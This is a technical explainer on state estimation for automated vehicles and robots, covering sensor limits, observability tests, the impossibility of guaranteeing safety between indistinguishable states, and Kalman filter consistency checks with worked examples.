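# Sensor data, state estimation, and the limits of knowing an AI agent's environment

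## States, measurements and estimates

State estimation means calculating a system's present condition from sensor readings, which are usually incomplete and nearly always noisy. It belongs to control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system towards a desired behaviour, and its best-known method, the Kalman filter, dates from 1960. AI agents that act in the physical world, such as automated cars and delivery robots, depend heavily on state estimation because they have little contact with their surroundings except through sensors. How well an agent can estimate its surroundings therefore limits what its designer can promise about its effects.

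An automated car approaches a pedestrian standing near a crossing. Its sensors receive light, laser pulses and radio waves from the scene. A perception system, the software that turns raw sensor data into objects, positions and classes, detects the pedestrian. From this reading and earlier ones, the car's computer estimates where the pedestrian is and how fast they are moving, then uses the estimate to choose an action, such as gentle braking. The car slows, and the pedestrian may notice and step out, so the next readings come from a scene that the car has changed. This loop of environment, sensor, estimate, action and effect runs many times a second.

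### The model

The state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will evolve. *Stochastic State Estimation*, a course chapter from Duke University, gives the example of a mass on a spring. Predicting its motion requires its velocity as well as its position, because at a given position the mass could be moving in either direction. For the car and the pedestrian, four numbers make a workable state: the car's distance d from the crossing, its speed s, the pedestrian's distance p from the edge of the lane, and their walking speed q towards it. Treating these four as sufficient is an assumption, because a pedestrian who has noticed the car may behave differently from one who has not.

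Two equations describe the rest:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

Here k counts time steps and x is the state. The input u is the agent's action. The disturbance w stands for influences on the state that the agent neither chooses nor can predict, and the function f, the dynamics, turns all of these into the next state. In the second equation y is the measurement, v is the measurement noise, and h is the measurement model: the assumed rule linking the state to the sensor's reading. With steps of a tenth of a second, the dynamics at the crossing could be:

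d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.1 s(k)

s(k+1) = s(k) + 0.1 u(k)

p(k+1) = p(k) − 0.1 q(k)

q(k+1) = q(k) + w(k)

The input u is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, and w is any change in the pedestrian's pace. If the sensors measure d, s and p, each with some noise, then y has three entries. It doesn't include q, the walking speed, so the car has to infer q from successive positions.

Engineers can describe noise by stating only which values are possible or by also giving each value a probability, and the choice affects what they can later guarantee. *Sensors* (LaValle, 2020), part of an online textbook on robot planning, gives the example of a sensor that measures a whole number x with an error of −1, 0 or 1. A reading of 7 means x could be 6, 7 or 8. A second sensor reports only whether x is odd or even, and a disturbance of 0 or 1 may flip its output. Without probabilities, its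 reading gives no information about x, since every whole number is consistent with it. If one disturbance is known to be more likely than the other, the same reading gives some information.

The disturbance w often also accounts for physics that the modeller left out. The Duke chapter's worked example tracks a mortar shell, ignores air drag, and adds a disturbance to compensate. The sizes of that disturbance and of the measurement noise are both guesses. This is ordinary practice and often works well enough, but any accuracy figure from the calculation depends on those guesses.

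### What the sensors measure

A camera records light and colour by direction, which makes it useful for telling a person from a post, but it does not measure distance directly. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that a camera can provide depth only through geometric estimation. For example, an adult 1.8 m tall at 18 m and a child 1.2 m tall at 12 m have the same height in the image. Glare, darkness and bad weather also degrade the image.

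Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return, though some models measure a shift in frequency instead. A pulse reflected from an object 20 m away returns after about 133 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 cm. The measurements form an accurate three-dimensional set of points. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter and weaken the beam, which leaves fewer points and more noise, and glass causes problems in any weather, according to the review *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025).

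Radar sends out radio waves and estimates range, velocity and angle. It works in the dark, but its resolution is low and its performance depends on the target's material. Metal returns a strong signal, while wood and glass may hardly show. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that radar is less sensitive to static objects and gets weak reflections from pedestrians, so a person standing still at the kerb is among the hardest targets for it to detect. Possenti and colleagues cite work on radars degraded by water and dust on their surface, so the review's description of radar as unaffected by weather is too strong.

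Designers combine the three sensors because their weaknesses differ, as the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) explains. In the model, combining them makes y longer and gives h more parts. A parked van can still block all three at once, and none of them measures whether the pedestrian intends to cross.

### Estimate, belief and policy

An estimate is a value of the state computed mainly from the measurements so far. LaValle's *Sensors and Information Spaces* (2020) lists two other inputs, the initial conditions and the actions already taken. For example, after a car has braked for a second, its estimated speed should be lower, even before the next measurement.

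The usual summary of an estimate's quality is the error covariance, a matrix whose diagonal entries give the expected squared size of each estimation error and whose off-diagonal entries show how the errors vary together. Suppose the errors in the pedestrian's position p and walking speed q have standard deviations of 0.2 m and 0.3 m/s. The diagonal entries are the squares, 0.04 and 0.09. The off-diagonal entry might be −0.03, because a reading that puts the pedestrian too far from the lane also makes their approach look too slow. These errors add up when the position is projected forward. One second ahead, its standard deviation is 0.44 m, against 0.36 m if the errors were unrelated, even assuming the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed.

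A covariance describes the spread of error around a single value, which can mislead when the true state may be near any of several separate values. For example, a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van may come out at its front or its rear. If the two are equally likely, the average places the pedestrian at the middle of the van with zero velocity. A belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given all the measurements, can represent both possibilities. Czarnecki and Salay (2019) treat perception this way in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. In their example, a pedestrian's true state may be "standing still" while the algorithm holds several hypotheses, each with its own credibility. Some perception software outputs only a point estimate, so engineers must judge its uncertainty from other evidence, such as test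 results.

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from past measurements. The list of past measurements grows without end, which would make such a rule awkward to write down, but the belief contains everything in that list that matters for choosing well. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) therefore splits the agent into a filter, which is an algorithm that updates the belief with each new measurement, and a controller, which maps the belief to an action. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) recounts that, for the standard mathematical form of the problem, finding the exact best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. Over an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

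Many designers therefore take a shortcut, which LaValle calls the classical approach. They estimate the state as well as they can, plan as if the estimate were correct, and prove, "or hope", that the plan will still work if the estimate is off by a reasonable amount.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An estimate can be wrong because the sensor measurements are noisy, because they don't reveal some part of the state, or because the model leaves out something that exists.

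Noise is the easiest sensor problem to handle. Averaging four independent readings of the same quantity halves the typical error, provided the quantity doesn't change while the readings are taken, as a pedestrian's position might.

Repeating the same reading does not reveal hidden parts of the state. However many pictures a camera takes from the same place, they will not show the person behind the van. In LaValle's clearest example, a sensor returns the first of two numbers and never the second, so a reading leaves the second entirely unknown. The camera image of the adult or the child is a milder case, since it determines the ratio of height to distance but neither quantity alone. Moving the car helps to tell them apart. After the car has driven 6 m closer, the adult would be 12 m away and the child only 6 m, and the child's image would be a third taller than the adult's. A system is observable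 when its inputs and outputs over time determine its state in this way.

In both cases the agent's world model, the description of the environment it uses to plan, has a variable for the unknown fact. The model includes the pedestrian's position, and the belief can spread over possible positions to reflect the doubt. The belief cannot reflect doubt in this way about something the world model leaves out. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. A system that has only this concept and concepts for vehicles and riders cannot represent a deer. The error covariance will not grow when a deer appears, because the computer calculates it from f, h and the assumed noise, none of which includes deer.

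Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, make similar distinctions for automated driving. They call randomness within a model aleatory uncertainty, inexact knowledge of the model epistemic uncertainty, and complete ignorance of something relevant ontological uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is close to noise, and the deer illustrates ontological uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty matches hidden state less well, because it concerns the model's accuracy and parameters, whereas a pedestrian behind a van is a fact about the scene. The two do overlap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car's wheel diameters, which the car needs to measure its speed. They are poorly known at the start and better known after some driving. An engineer can add them to the state and estimate them along with everything else.

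Under the same framework, the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is not crucial, since probability theory can carry both through to an estimate of risk. That seems right for those two kinds of uncertainty, but it is much harder to believe for things the model leaves out. Gansch and Adee try to account for such things by adding an "unknown" category. In their example, a classifier recognises cars and pedestrians, and they assign 60% of encounters to cars, 30% to pedestrians and 10% to unknown objects. The classifier fails to report known objects 4.5% of the time and unknown ones 70% of the time. On these numbers, unknown objects make up more than 60% of those the system misses entirely. The exercise helps show where the danger might be, but the 10% is not based on data, and a system that recognises only cars and pedestrians cannot collect that data by itself.

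### The true state and the estimate

A guarantee is a statement about behaviour or outcomes that holds whenever its listed assumptions hold. An engineer could guarantee that the car brakes fully whenever its estimated distance to a pedestrian is 11 m or less. This is a guarantee about behaviour, and checking it requires only the software and the brakes. A guarantee that the car does not hit the pedestrian is about an outcome, which depends on the true distance, and the car has only an estimate of that. The central question about any agent that acts on sensor data is how much can be guaranteed about outcomes when the agent has only estimates.

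At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, the car needs 10 m to stop, so the 11 m rule leaves 1 m to spare if the estimate is exact. If the belief about the distance is instead Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 m, then when the estimate reaches 11 m, there is a 16% chance that the true distance is already below 10 m, which is too short for the car to stop.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) analyses the general form of this failure. Engineers can often compute the set of states from which a crash can no longer be avoided in the worst case, and install an override that takes control at the edge of that set. The computation assumes that the state is known exactly. Paudel and Borquez argue that applying the override to an estimate is unsound because the true state may already be inside the set when the override engages, and because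 the estimation error keeps changing, so a margin wide enough at one moment may be too narrow later. A large fixed margin would make the car drive more cautiously than necessary wherever its estimate is good.

One remedy is to bound the error. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 m, the 11 m rule is sound after all, ignoring reaction time. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a general result of this type. It constructs a set such that the true state is safe as long as the estimate stays inside the set. Where no hard bound exists, a probabilistic guarantee can replace it. With the Gaussian belief above, braking at 12.3 m cuts the chance of being too late from 16% to 1%. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) gives a condition on the estimate that ensures the true state is safe with a stated probability.

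Paudel and Borquez aim for a chosen probability of safety at each instant, and they state that they do not establish it for a whole trajectory. A car that ran an independent 1% risk of failure at each of 100 moments would have a 63% chance of failing at least once. Real estimation errors persist from one moment to the next, which usually makes the overall chance smaller, but it can still be far above 1%.

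Either remedy adds an assumption to the guarantee, either that the error never exceeds a certain size or that it follows a certain distribution. The car cannot check this assumption by comparing its estimate with the true state, so engineers normally derive it from f, h and the assumed noise. Before asking how large the error may be, they have to ask whether the measurements determine the state at all.

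## When measurements can determine the state

A single sensor reading rarely contains the whole state, but a series of readings may determine it, as successive positions determine the pedestrian's walking speed. The general theory of when this is possible dates from 1960, when Kalman asked in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* what kind of information a controller needs, and how much. He called a quantity observable if readings taken over a finite time determine its exact value. This is a lenient test because it leaves out noise. If perfect readings cannot determine the state, noisy ones cannot either.

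### The rank test

In a linear system, the two equations of the model take the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

where A, B and C are known matrices and the state x has n entries. Lall, in *Observability and state estimation*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, derives the test by asking when the readings determine the initial state x(0). The agent knows its own inputs u, so it can calculate their contribution to each reading and subtract it. This leaves

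y(0) = C x(0)

y(1) = C A x(0)

y(2) = C A² x(0)

and so on. Stacking C, CA, CA² and the rest on top of one another gives a matrix O, and the readings together equal O x(0). Now suppose that two different initial states x and x′ produce identical readings. Then O x = O x′, so O turns the difference x − x′ into zero. The readings therefore determine x(0) if and only if O turns no vector except zero into zero. That is the case exactly when O has rank n, meaning that its n columns are linearly independent.

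Waiting longer does not help a system that fails this test after n readings. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the matrix Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A, so every further reading is a weighted sum of earlier ones. It is enough to check the rows C, CA, up to CAⁿ⁻¹. Once x(0) is known, the model gives all the later states. (A system whose sensors may be faulty or hacked has to pass a stricter version of the test.)

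If the pedestrian walks at a constant speed and the state consists of the position p and the walking speed q, the matrix A has the rows (1, −0.1) and (0, 1). If the sensor measures position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, −0.1). Neither of these rows is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the state is observable. For example, consecutive readings of 3.00 m and 2.86 m imply a speed of 1.4 m/s.

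If the sensor measures only velocity, C and CA are both (0, 1), so the rank stays at 1 however many readings the car collects. A pedestrian 3 m from the lane and another 30 m from it, both walking at 1.4 m/s, would always produce the same readings. The course page *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design* gives the same pair of results and explains that measuring velocity alone fails because velocity yields position only if the starting point is already known.

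The timing of the readings can also matter. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, consider an oscillating particle whose position a sensor samples at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, the readings do not depend on the particle's velocity. For example, suppose a load hanging from a crane takes two seconds to complete each full swing. A camera that photographs it once a second records it alternately at two mirrored positions, and the pictures are the same whatever speed the load has as it passes those positions.

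### What stays hidden

The vectors that O turns into zero form the unobservable subspace. Adding any of them to the state leaves every reading unchanged, as MIT's *State-Space Systems* (2010) shows. In the velocity-only example, the subspace consists of all shifts in position. Lall concludes that for an unobservable system "no signal processing of any kind" can recover the state, and that includes neural networks. A network might use its training data to guess well where pedestrians usually walk, but that guess would not help locate a pedestrian who is somewhere unusual.

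*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) divides a linear system into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect each part and whether the outputs reveal it. Experiments that record only inputs and outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. For a designer, the most troubling part is the one that an agent can change but not observe. For example, a delivery robot whose only sensor measures wheel speed changes its position with every action, but no record of its readings can show where it is.

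Some hidden quantities matter little because they decay to zero by themselves. Control theorists call a system detectable if everything in its unobservable subspace does this. Dahleh and colleagues' lectures give a test for linear systems. Such a system has a hidden part exactly when some nonzero vector v satisfies both Av = λv, so each time step multiplies it by λ, and Cv = 0, so it never appears in the readings. Detectability requires every such λ to have a magnitude below 1.

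The MIT lecture gives a continuous-time example in which a variable z does not affect the sensor reading and obeys dz/dt = −z + u. An agent that knows u can run this equation from any initial guess, and less than 1% of the initial error remains after five seconds. In the velocity-only case, λ is exactly 1, so an initial error in position never shrinks. Real sensors add further error. If the wheel-speed reading is always 0.01 m/s too high, the robot's estimated position drifts by 36 m in an hour.

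Detectability limits the hidden error only in the long run. During the first few seconds, that error can be as large as the agent's initial uncertainty about the state, so a guarantee that covers those seconds has to include a bound on that uncertainty.

### How well a state can be seen

A system can pass the rank test even when noisy readings give only a poor estimate of its state. The observability Gramian, W = OᵀO, measures how strongly the readings respond to each part of the state. Lall shows that if every reading has independent noise with variance σ², the least-squares estimate of x(0) has error covariance σ²W⁻¹.

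Suppose the car measures the pedestrian's position every tenth of a second with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Two readings pass the rank test, but the standard deviation of the estimated walking speed is then 2.8 m/s, twice the actual speed. It falls to 0.19 m/s after eleven readings, which take one second, and to 0.07 m/s after two seconds. These figures hold only if the pedestrian keeps the same pace throughout, so an estimate from a longer observation is less affected by noise but relies more on that assumption.

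*Neural-inspired Measurement Observability* (2022) describes two summary numbers that Krener and Ide compute from the Gramian. The unobservability index is one divided by the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue, so it reflects the combination of state variables that the readings reveal least. In the pedestrian example, it falls from about 200 after two readings to 1.2 after eleven. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Both numbers depend on the units, so measuring position in centimetres and speed in metres per second would change them even if the sensor stayed the same. They are best for comparing sensors or manoeuvres in the same units.

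*Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) extends the same idea to how large an error in the state could go undetected at a given noise level. By that standard, some systems that pass the rank test are practically unobservable, and some that fail it are practically observable, with a small remaining ambiguity. This standard is more useful than the rank test for a safety guarantee, since a car can tolerate an ambiguity of a few centimetres.

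### When movement decides the answer

In a linear system, the agent's inputs don't affect observability, because the agent can always subtract their contribution from the readings. Most sensors are nonlinear; a camera responds to height divided by distance. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, extended the theory to such systems. They call two states indistinguishable if every allowed input produces the same outputs from both. A system may therefore be observable even if some inputs fail to separate certain states, and an agent that uses only those inputs can't tell those states apart.

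Hermann and Krener's rank test replaces C, CA and the following rows with the measurement functions, their rates of change along each motion the inputs allow, the rates at which those rates change, and so on. If the gradients of all these functions at a state span n dimensions, the agent can tell that state from its neighbours, but may still confuse it with a distant one. In their example, the outputs are the cosine and sine of x, which distinguish nearby values but never x from x + 2π, like a dial that shows a shaft's angle but not how many turns it has made. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) adds that the nonlinear test is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be observable.

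Engineers can also approximate the Gramian by simulation. In the method that *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) describes, they shift each entry of the initial state up and down by a small amount, run the model with the same inputs, and record how much the outputs differ. Repeating this for several planned paths shows which would reveal the most about the state.

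A single moving camera is the standard example of a sensor that can't determine the full state. If every distance in a scene and every distance the camera travels grow by the same factor, the images do not change. A camera on a car driving down a street would record the same film as a camera on a toy car driving through a 1:50 model of the street at a fiftieth of the speed. *Scalix* (2026) still lists this ambiguity in scale as a limit of mapping with one camera, and notes that the estimated scale also drifts over long routes.

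An accelerometer can supply the missing scale, provided the camera accelerates. *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Hailu, Gebregziabher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sensor measures gravity and the camera's own acceleration together. Gravity has a known, fixed size, while the acceleration inferred from the images grows with the assumed scale, so only the right scale makes gravity and the inferred acceleration together match the reading. In the paper's formula, the information each sample gives about scale is proportional to the square of the acceleration, so it is zero when the camera moves in a straight line at constant speed.

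A small robot drove along three paths, each 3 m long and taking 30 seconds. The error in scale was 9.2% on a straight line, 6.4% on a circle and 4.8% on a figure of eight. This order fits the theory, but the gap between the line and the circle is harder to explain. The index of how strongly a path excites the sensor is almost the same for those two, and tens of thousands of times higher for the figure of eight. *Observability Analysis of Aided INS with Heterogeneous Features* (2018) also finds that the scale is unobservable when acceleration is constant from the platform's own point of view, as it is when driving steadily round a circle, because an unknown constant error in the accelerometer could account for that acceleration. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a figure of eight to determine scale than for using a circle.

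A different sensor can remove the need to manoeuvre. According to *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2021), adding a single range measurement makes the scale observable without acceleration, though a hovering drone must move before it can locate the points that the range sensor doesn't hit. Stereo and depth cameras measure scale directly.

Even with informative motion, a camera and an accelerometer leave global position and heading unobservable. This is harmless when avoiding a pedestrian, since only relative positions matter. Kalman's original definition of observability covers such cases because it applies to single linear functions of the state, such as the distance between two road users, as well as to the whole state.

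### Tracking by direction alone

The same scaling problem appears when an observer measures only the direction of a moving target, as navies have long done with ships. Let r be the target's initial position relative to the observer and v its relative velocity. If the observer and target both move at constant velocity, the relative position at time t is r + vt. Doubling r and v doubles this vector without changing its direction. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a ship 1 km away with a relative speed of 5 m/s from one 2 km away with a relative speed of 10 m/s.

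A turn by the observer removes the ambiguity because it adds a displacement of known size, which does not double when the other distances do. In *Observability-Enhanced Target Motion Estimation via Bearing-Box*, Zhang, Ning and Zhao (2026) state that the observer must have higher-order motion than the target, for instance a changing velocity if the target's is constant, and that part of that motion must be perpendicular to the line of sight. *A Bearing-Angle Approach for Unknown Target Motion Analysis Based on Visual Measurements* (2024) traces such conditions to work by Nardone and Aidala in 1981, which Fogel and Gavish extended in 1988 to targets with more complicated motion. *A Recursive Total Least Squares Solution for Bearing-Only Target Motion Analysis* (2025) uses them to design a control law that makes the observer circle its target, which makes the estimate faster and more accurate.

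Zhang and colleagues point out that sideways manoeuvres are often unsafe or impossible in traffic. They use a detector that draws a three-dimensional box around an object, which gives the object's apparent size and proportions as well as its direction. With this extra information, the observer no longer needs to move sideways, though it still needs higher-order motion.

The adult at 18 m and the child at 12 m show why. Driving closer would distinguish them if both were known to be standing still, but either might be moving. At a constant 10 m/s, the car would record the same image heights from a standing adult as from a child running away from it at 3.3 m/s. If the car instead braked from that speed at 5 m/s², after one second the adult would be 10.5 m away and the child 7.8 m, and the child's image would be about a tenth smaller than the adult's. In this example, the manoeuvre that distinguishes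 the two cases also happens to be the cautious one.

Zhang and colleagues remove the need for higher-order motion by the observer when the target is a small multi-rotor drone. Such a drone has to tilt to accelerate, so a stationary observer can infer its acceleration from its visible tilt and track it while it manoeuvres. The method relies on this link between tilt and acceleration, so it would not carry over to a pedestrian.

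### Another driver's intention

The rank test assumes that the agent knows the inputs and can subtract their effect from the measurements. But another driver's steering and braking are also inputs, and the automated car doesn't receive them. An exercise by Dahleh and colleagues shows that the initial state of an observable system can still be determined from the outputs alone if the inputs don't affect the first n readings.

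Another car's position and speed meet this condition. With steps of a tenth of a second, the first two positions y(0) and y(1) give its initial speed, (y(1) − y(0))/0.1. The driver's first acceleration doesn't affect the position until the third reading, y(2), when the automated car can calculate that acceleration as (y(2) − 2y(1) + y(0))/0.01. Without noise, the automated car can reconstruct every acceleration the other driver chose, two steps late. With an error of 0.2 m in each position, the calculated acceleration would have a standard deviation of 49 m/s², about five times gravity, so in practice the automated car needs a longer record or a sensor that measures speed.

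A driver's intention concerns future inputs, and until it affects something measurable, a driver who plans to turn produces the same readings as one who plans to go straight. Engineers can add the intention to the state and link it to early signs such as an indicator light or a drop in speed. The car can then infer intentions, but only as reliably as drivers follow the assumed link, and some drivers turn without indicating.

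### Two states with the same measurements

An automated car is driving on a two-lane, one-way street when another car comes towards it the wrong way, straddling the line between the lanes. The other driver is about to move into the left or right lane, as seen from the automated car. Braking won't help, because the other car would still hit the automated car if it stopped. The automated car must commit to a lane before it can see which one the other driver chooses. The state is L if the other driver will go left and R if they will go right.

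The argument that no policy can guarantee safety here has four steps.

1. Until the moment of choice, L and R produce the same measurements in response to the same actions.
2. A policy chooses actions from past measurements. Its first action is therefore the same in both states, so the next measurement is the same, so the second action is the same, and so on up to the moment of choice.
3. The left lane leads to a collision in L and the right lane leads to one in R. No available action is safe in both.
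4. The policy therefore fails in at least one of the two states.

Choosing at random does not help. A policy that picks the left lane with probability r fails with probability r in L and 1 − r in R, so in at least one of them it fails with probability at least one half. A faster computer or a better-trained network doesn't help either, because whatever it calculates from the measurements is still a policy.

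Usually the measurements differ a little, and the argument then gives a number, which statisticians know as Le Cam's two-point bound. The total variation distance between two probability distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let F be the set of measurement records after which the policy chooses the left lane. In L the policy fails with probability P_L(F), and in R it fails with probability 1 − P_R(F). The sum of the two is 1 − (P_R(F) − P_L(F)), which is at least 1 − TV. The larger failure probability is at least half of the sum:

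worst-case failure probability ≥ (1 − TV)/2

With TV = 0.9 the bound is 5%, which is still far too high a failure rate for a car. Suppose the oncoming car drifts 0.33 m towards the lane its driver will choose, and the automated car measures this drift once, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.2 m. This gives a TV of 0.9. The best policy picks the lane away from the measured drift and fails about 5% of the time in either state, which matches the bound. Four independent readings of the same drift would lower the failure rate to about 0.05%, but if all four shared the same error, it would stay at about 5%.

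### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes that both states are possible and that the guarantee must cover both. If drivers in this position moved right only once in a million encounters, a car that always chose the right lane would rarely crash. That is a claim about averages, and it depends on the one-in-a-million estimate being correct. A designer can also exclude R by explicitly assuming that the other driver will go left. The guarantee is then valid, but it does not cover encounters in which the driver goes right.

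It also assumes that no policy can make the measurements more different before the choice is due. In the noisy version, TV has to be at most 0.9 for every policy the car could follow, including those that move the car to gather information. Braking distinguishes the adult from the child, and edging forward may reveal who is behind a van. Such movements take time and must be safe in both states.

The remaining assumption, that no single action is safe in both states, is the one a designer can do the most about. Suppose a van may be hiding a child who would step out 3 m ahead of the car. Ignoring reaction time, a car that needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s needs only 2.5 m from 5 m/s with the same brakes. The slower car still can't observe whether the child is there, but it can stop in time if the child steps out. The car can therefore be safe without being able to determine the state, as long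 as states with the same measurements have a safe action in common and the car chooses its speed while such an action still exists.

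## How filters estimate the state, and the error they cannot remove

Even when the measurements determine the state in principle, their noise leaves some error in every estimate. A filter reduces this error by combining each new measurement with a prediction based on the earlier ones. It also calculates the expected size of the remaining error, which determines the margin needed in a braking rule.

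### Predicting and updating

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, solved the problem for linear systems. The model is the linear one from before, with a disturbance w and measurement noise v:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Both w and v have zero mean and known covariances, Q and R. They are independent of each other and from one step to the next. The Kalman filter stores an estimate x̂ and its error covariance P. At each time step it first predicts the next state:

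x̂⁻ = A x̂ + B u

P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q

The minus sign marks values from before the new measurement, which Welch and Bishop (2004), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, call a priori. When the measurement y arrives, the filter updates the prediction:

ν = y − C x̂⁻

S = C P⁻ Cᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Cᵀ S⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K ν

P = P⁻ − K C P⁻

The innovation ν is the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction of it, and S is the innovation's predicted covariance. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves in response to the innovation. It is large when the prediction is uncertain compared with the measurement.

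Suppose a buoy drifts along a channel. Each second it moves by a random amount with variance 1 m², and a sensor measures its position with variance 2 m². Here A and C are both 1, and there is no input. If nothing is known about the initial position, the filter uses the first measurement as its estimate, with variance 2. One second later the predicted variance is 3, the gain is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6 and the updated variance is 1.2. After the next measurement the updated variance is 1.05. The predicted variance p converges to 2, the positive solution of p² − p − 2 = 0. The gain is then 0.5 and the updated variance is 1. With that gain, if the filter predicts 10 m and the sensor reads 14 m, the new estimate is 12 m.

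When the noise terms w and v are Gaussian, x̂ and P fully describe the belief about the state, and no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. For other noise, the Kalman filter is still the best estimator that is linear in the measurements, though a nonlinear one may do better.

### A covariance that does not depend on the data

The formulas for the error covariance P and the gain K do not contain the measurement y. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* obtains the gain directly from an equation for the covariance, so an engineer could calculate every future gain and error variance before the buoy is in the water.

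The reason is visible in the error itself. If the estimate is wrong by e after one measurement, then after the next it is wrong by

(1 − K)(e + w) − K v

The estimate's new error depends only on the old error and the new noise, not on the buoy's position or the sensor's readings. Its spread is therefore the same whatever the readings are. A reading 100 m from the prediction would move the estimate by 50 m, and the filter would still report a variance of 1. If the model is right, this does no harm, because such a reading would practically never occur.

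The same expression gives the real error variance V when the model is wrong. With the true values of Q and R, V settles where

V = (1 − K)² (V + Q) + K² R

Suppose engineers measured the sensor's noise in calm water, and waves then raise its variance from 2 to 8. The filter still uses a gain of 0.5, so its actual error variance V satisfies V = 0.25(V + 1) + 2, which gives V = 3, while the filter still reports an error variance of 1. Engineers call a filter overconfident, or inconsistent, when it understates its error covariance. *On the impact of observation error correlations in data assimilation* (2025) likewise uses one noise covariance for the gain and another for the real errors in satellite measurements of the sea surface.

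If a boat stays 3 m to one side of the estimated position, the filter's reported variance implies that the buoy will be beyond that margin 0.13% of the time. The real figure is 4.2%. A filter designed for the rough water would have a gain of 0.30 and an error variance of 2.37, so the wrong setting reduces accuracy fairly little. Its main effect is to make the reported variance wrong, and the boat's margin depends on that variance.

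A wrong starting estimate is much less serious than a wrong noise variance, whose effect does not fade because it enters the calculation again at every step. The buoy filter halves the initial error at each step, so less than 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives conditions under which nonlinear filters with a correct model also recover from a wrong initial belief.

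### Consistency tests

The innovations contain some evidence of the mismatch. If the model is correct, they have zero mean, covariance S and no correlation over time. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) describes the usual statistic, the normalised innovation squared (NIS), νᵀS⁻¹ν. If the model is correct, its expected value is the number of quantities in each measurement.

For the buoy, S is 4 and the NIS should average 1. In rough water, the real innovation variance is 12, with 4 from the prediction error and 8 from the sensor, so the NIS averages 3. Over 100 steps, a correct filter's average would fall between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases, so an average of 3 would be an obvious mismatch.

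Its cause would be less obvious. An unusually strong current that raised the variance of the buoy's movement from 1 to 7 would produce exactly the same average. The correlation between successive innovations distinguishes the two cases:

| True movement variance | True sensor variance | Real error variance | Average NIS | Correlation of successive innovations | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
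| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | +0.33 | 0.81 |

With the noisy sensor, the estimate follows the noise too closely, and successive innovations tend to have opposite signs. With the strong current, the estimate lags behind the buoy, and successive innovations tend to have the same sign. The gain needs opposite corrections in the two cases, so an engineer who looked only at the size of the innovations might make the filter worse.

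A constant error is harder to find. If the sensor always reads 5 m too far east, its readings look just like correct readings of a buoy 5 m further east, so the bias is unobservable from those readings. The innovations soon pass every test while the estimate stays 5 m off.

Engineers look for such errors by comparing the estimate with the true state in trials where they can measure the true state by other means. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the estimation error. Its average should equal the number of state variables. With the 5 m bias, the buoy filter's NEES would average 26 instead of 1. Ko and Shafieezadeh average the NEES over many independent runs and compare the result with the range expected from chance. For three state variables and 300 runs, 99% of averages should lie between 2.65 and 3.38.

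Good innovations do not ensure good estimates in practice either. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) compared several filters on recordings from road vehicles. On one dataset, OAFuser, which adapts to its own innovations, had the best position result in the NIS test but not in the NEES test.

### Nonlinear systems

Kalman's formulas require linear dynamics and a linear measurement model, and many sensors have neither. An extended Kalman filter approximates f and h by linear functions at the current estimate, then applies the same formulas. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) traces its first use to the Apollo programme and says it is still prevalent in research and industry. The approximation worsens as the functions curve more or the estimate moves further from the truth. An unscented Kalman filter avoids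 linearising by passing a small set of chosen points through f and h and computing a mean and covariance from the results.

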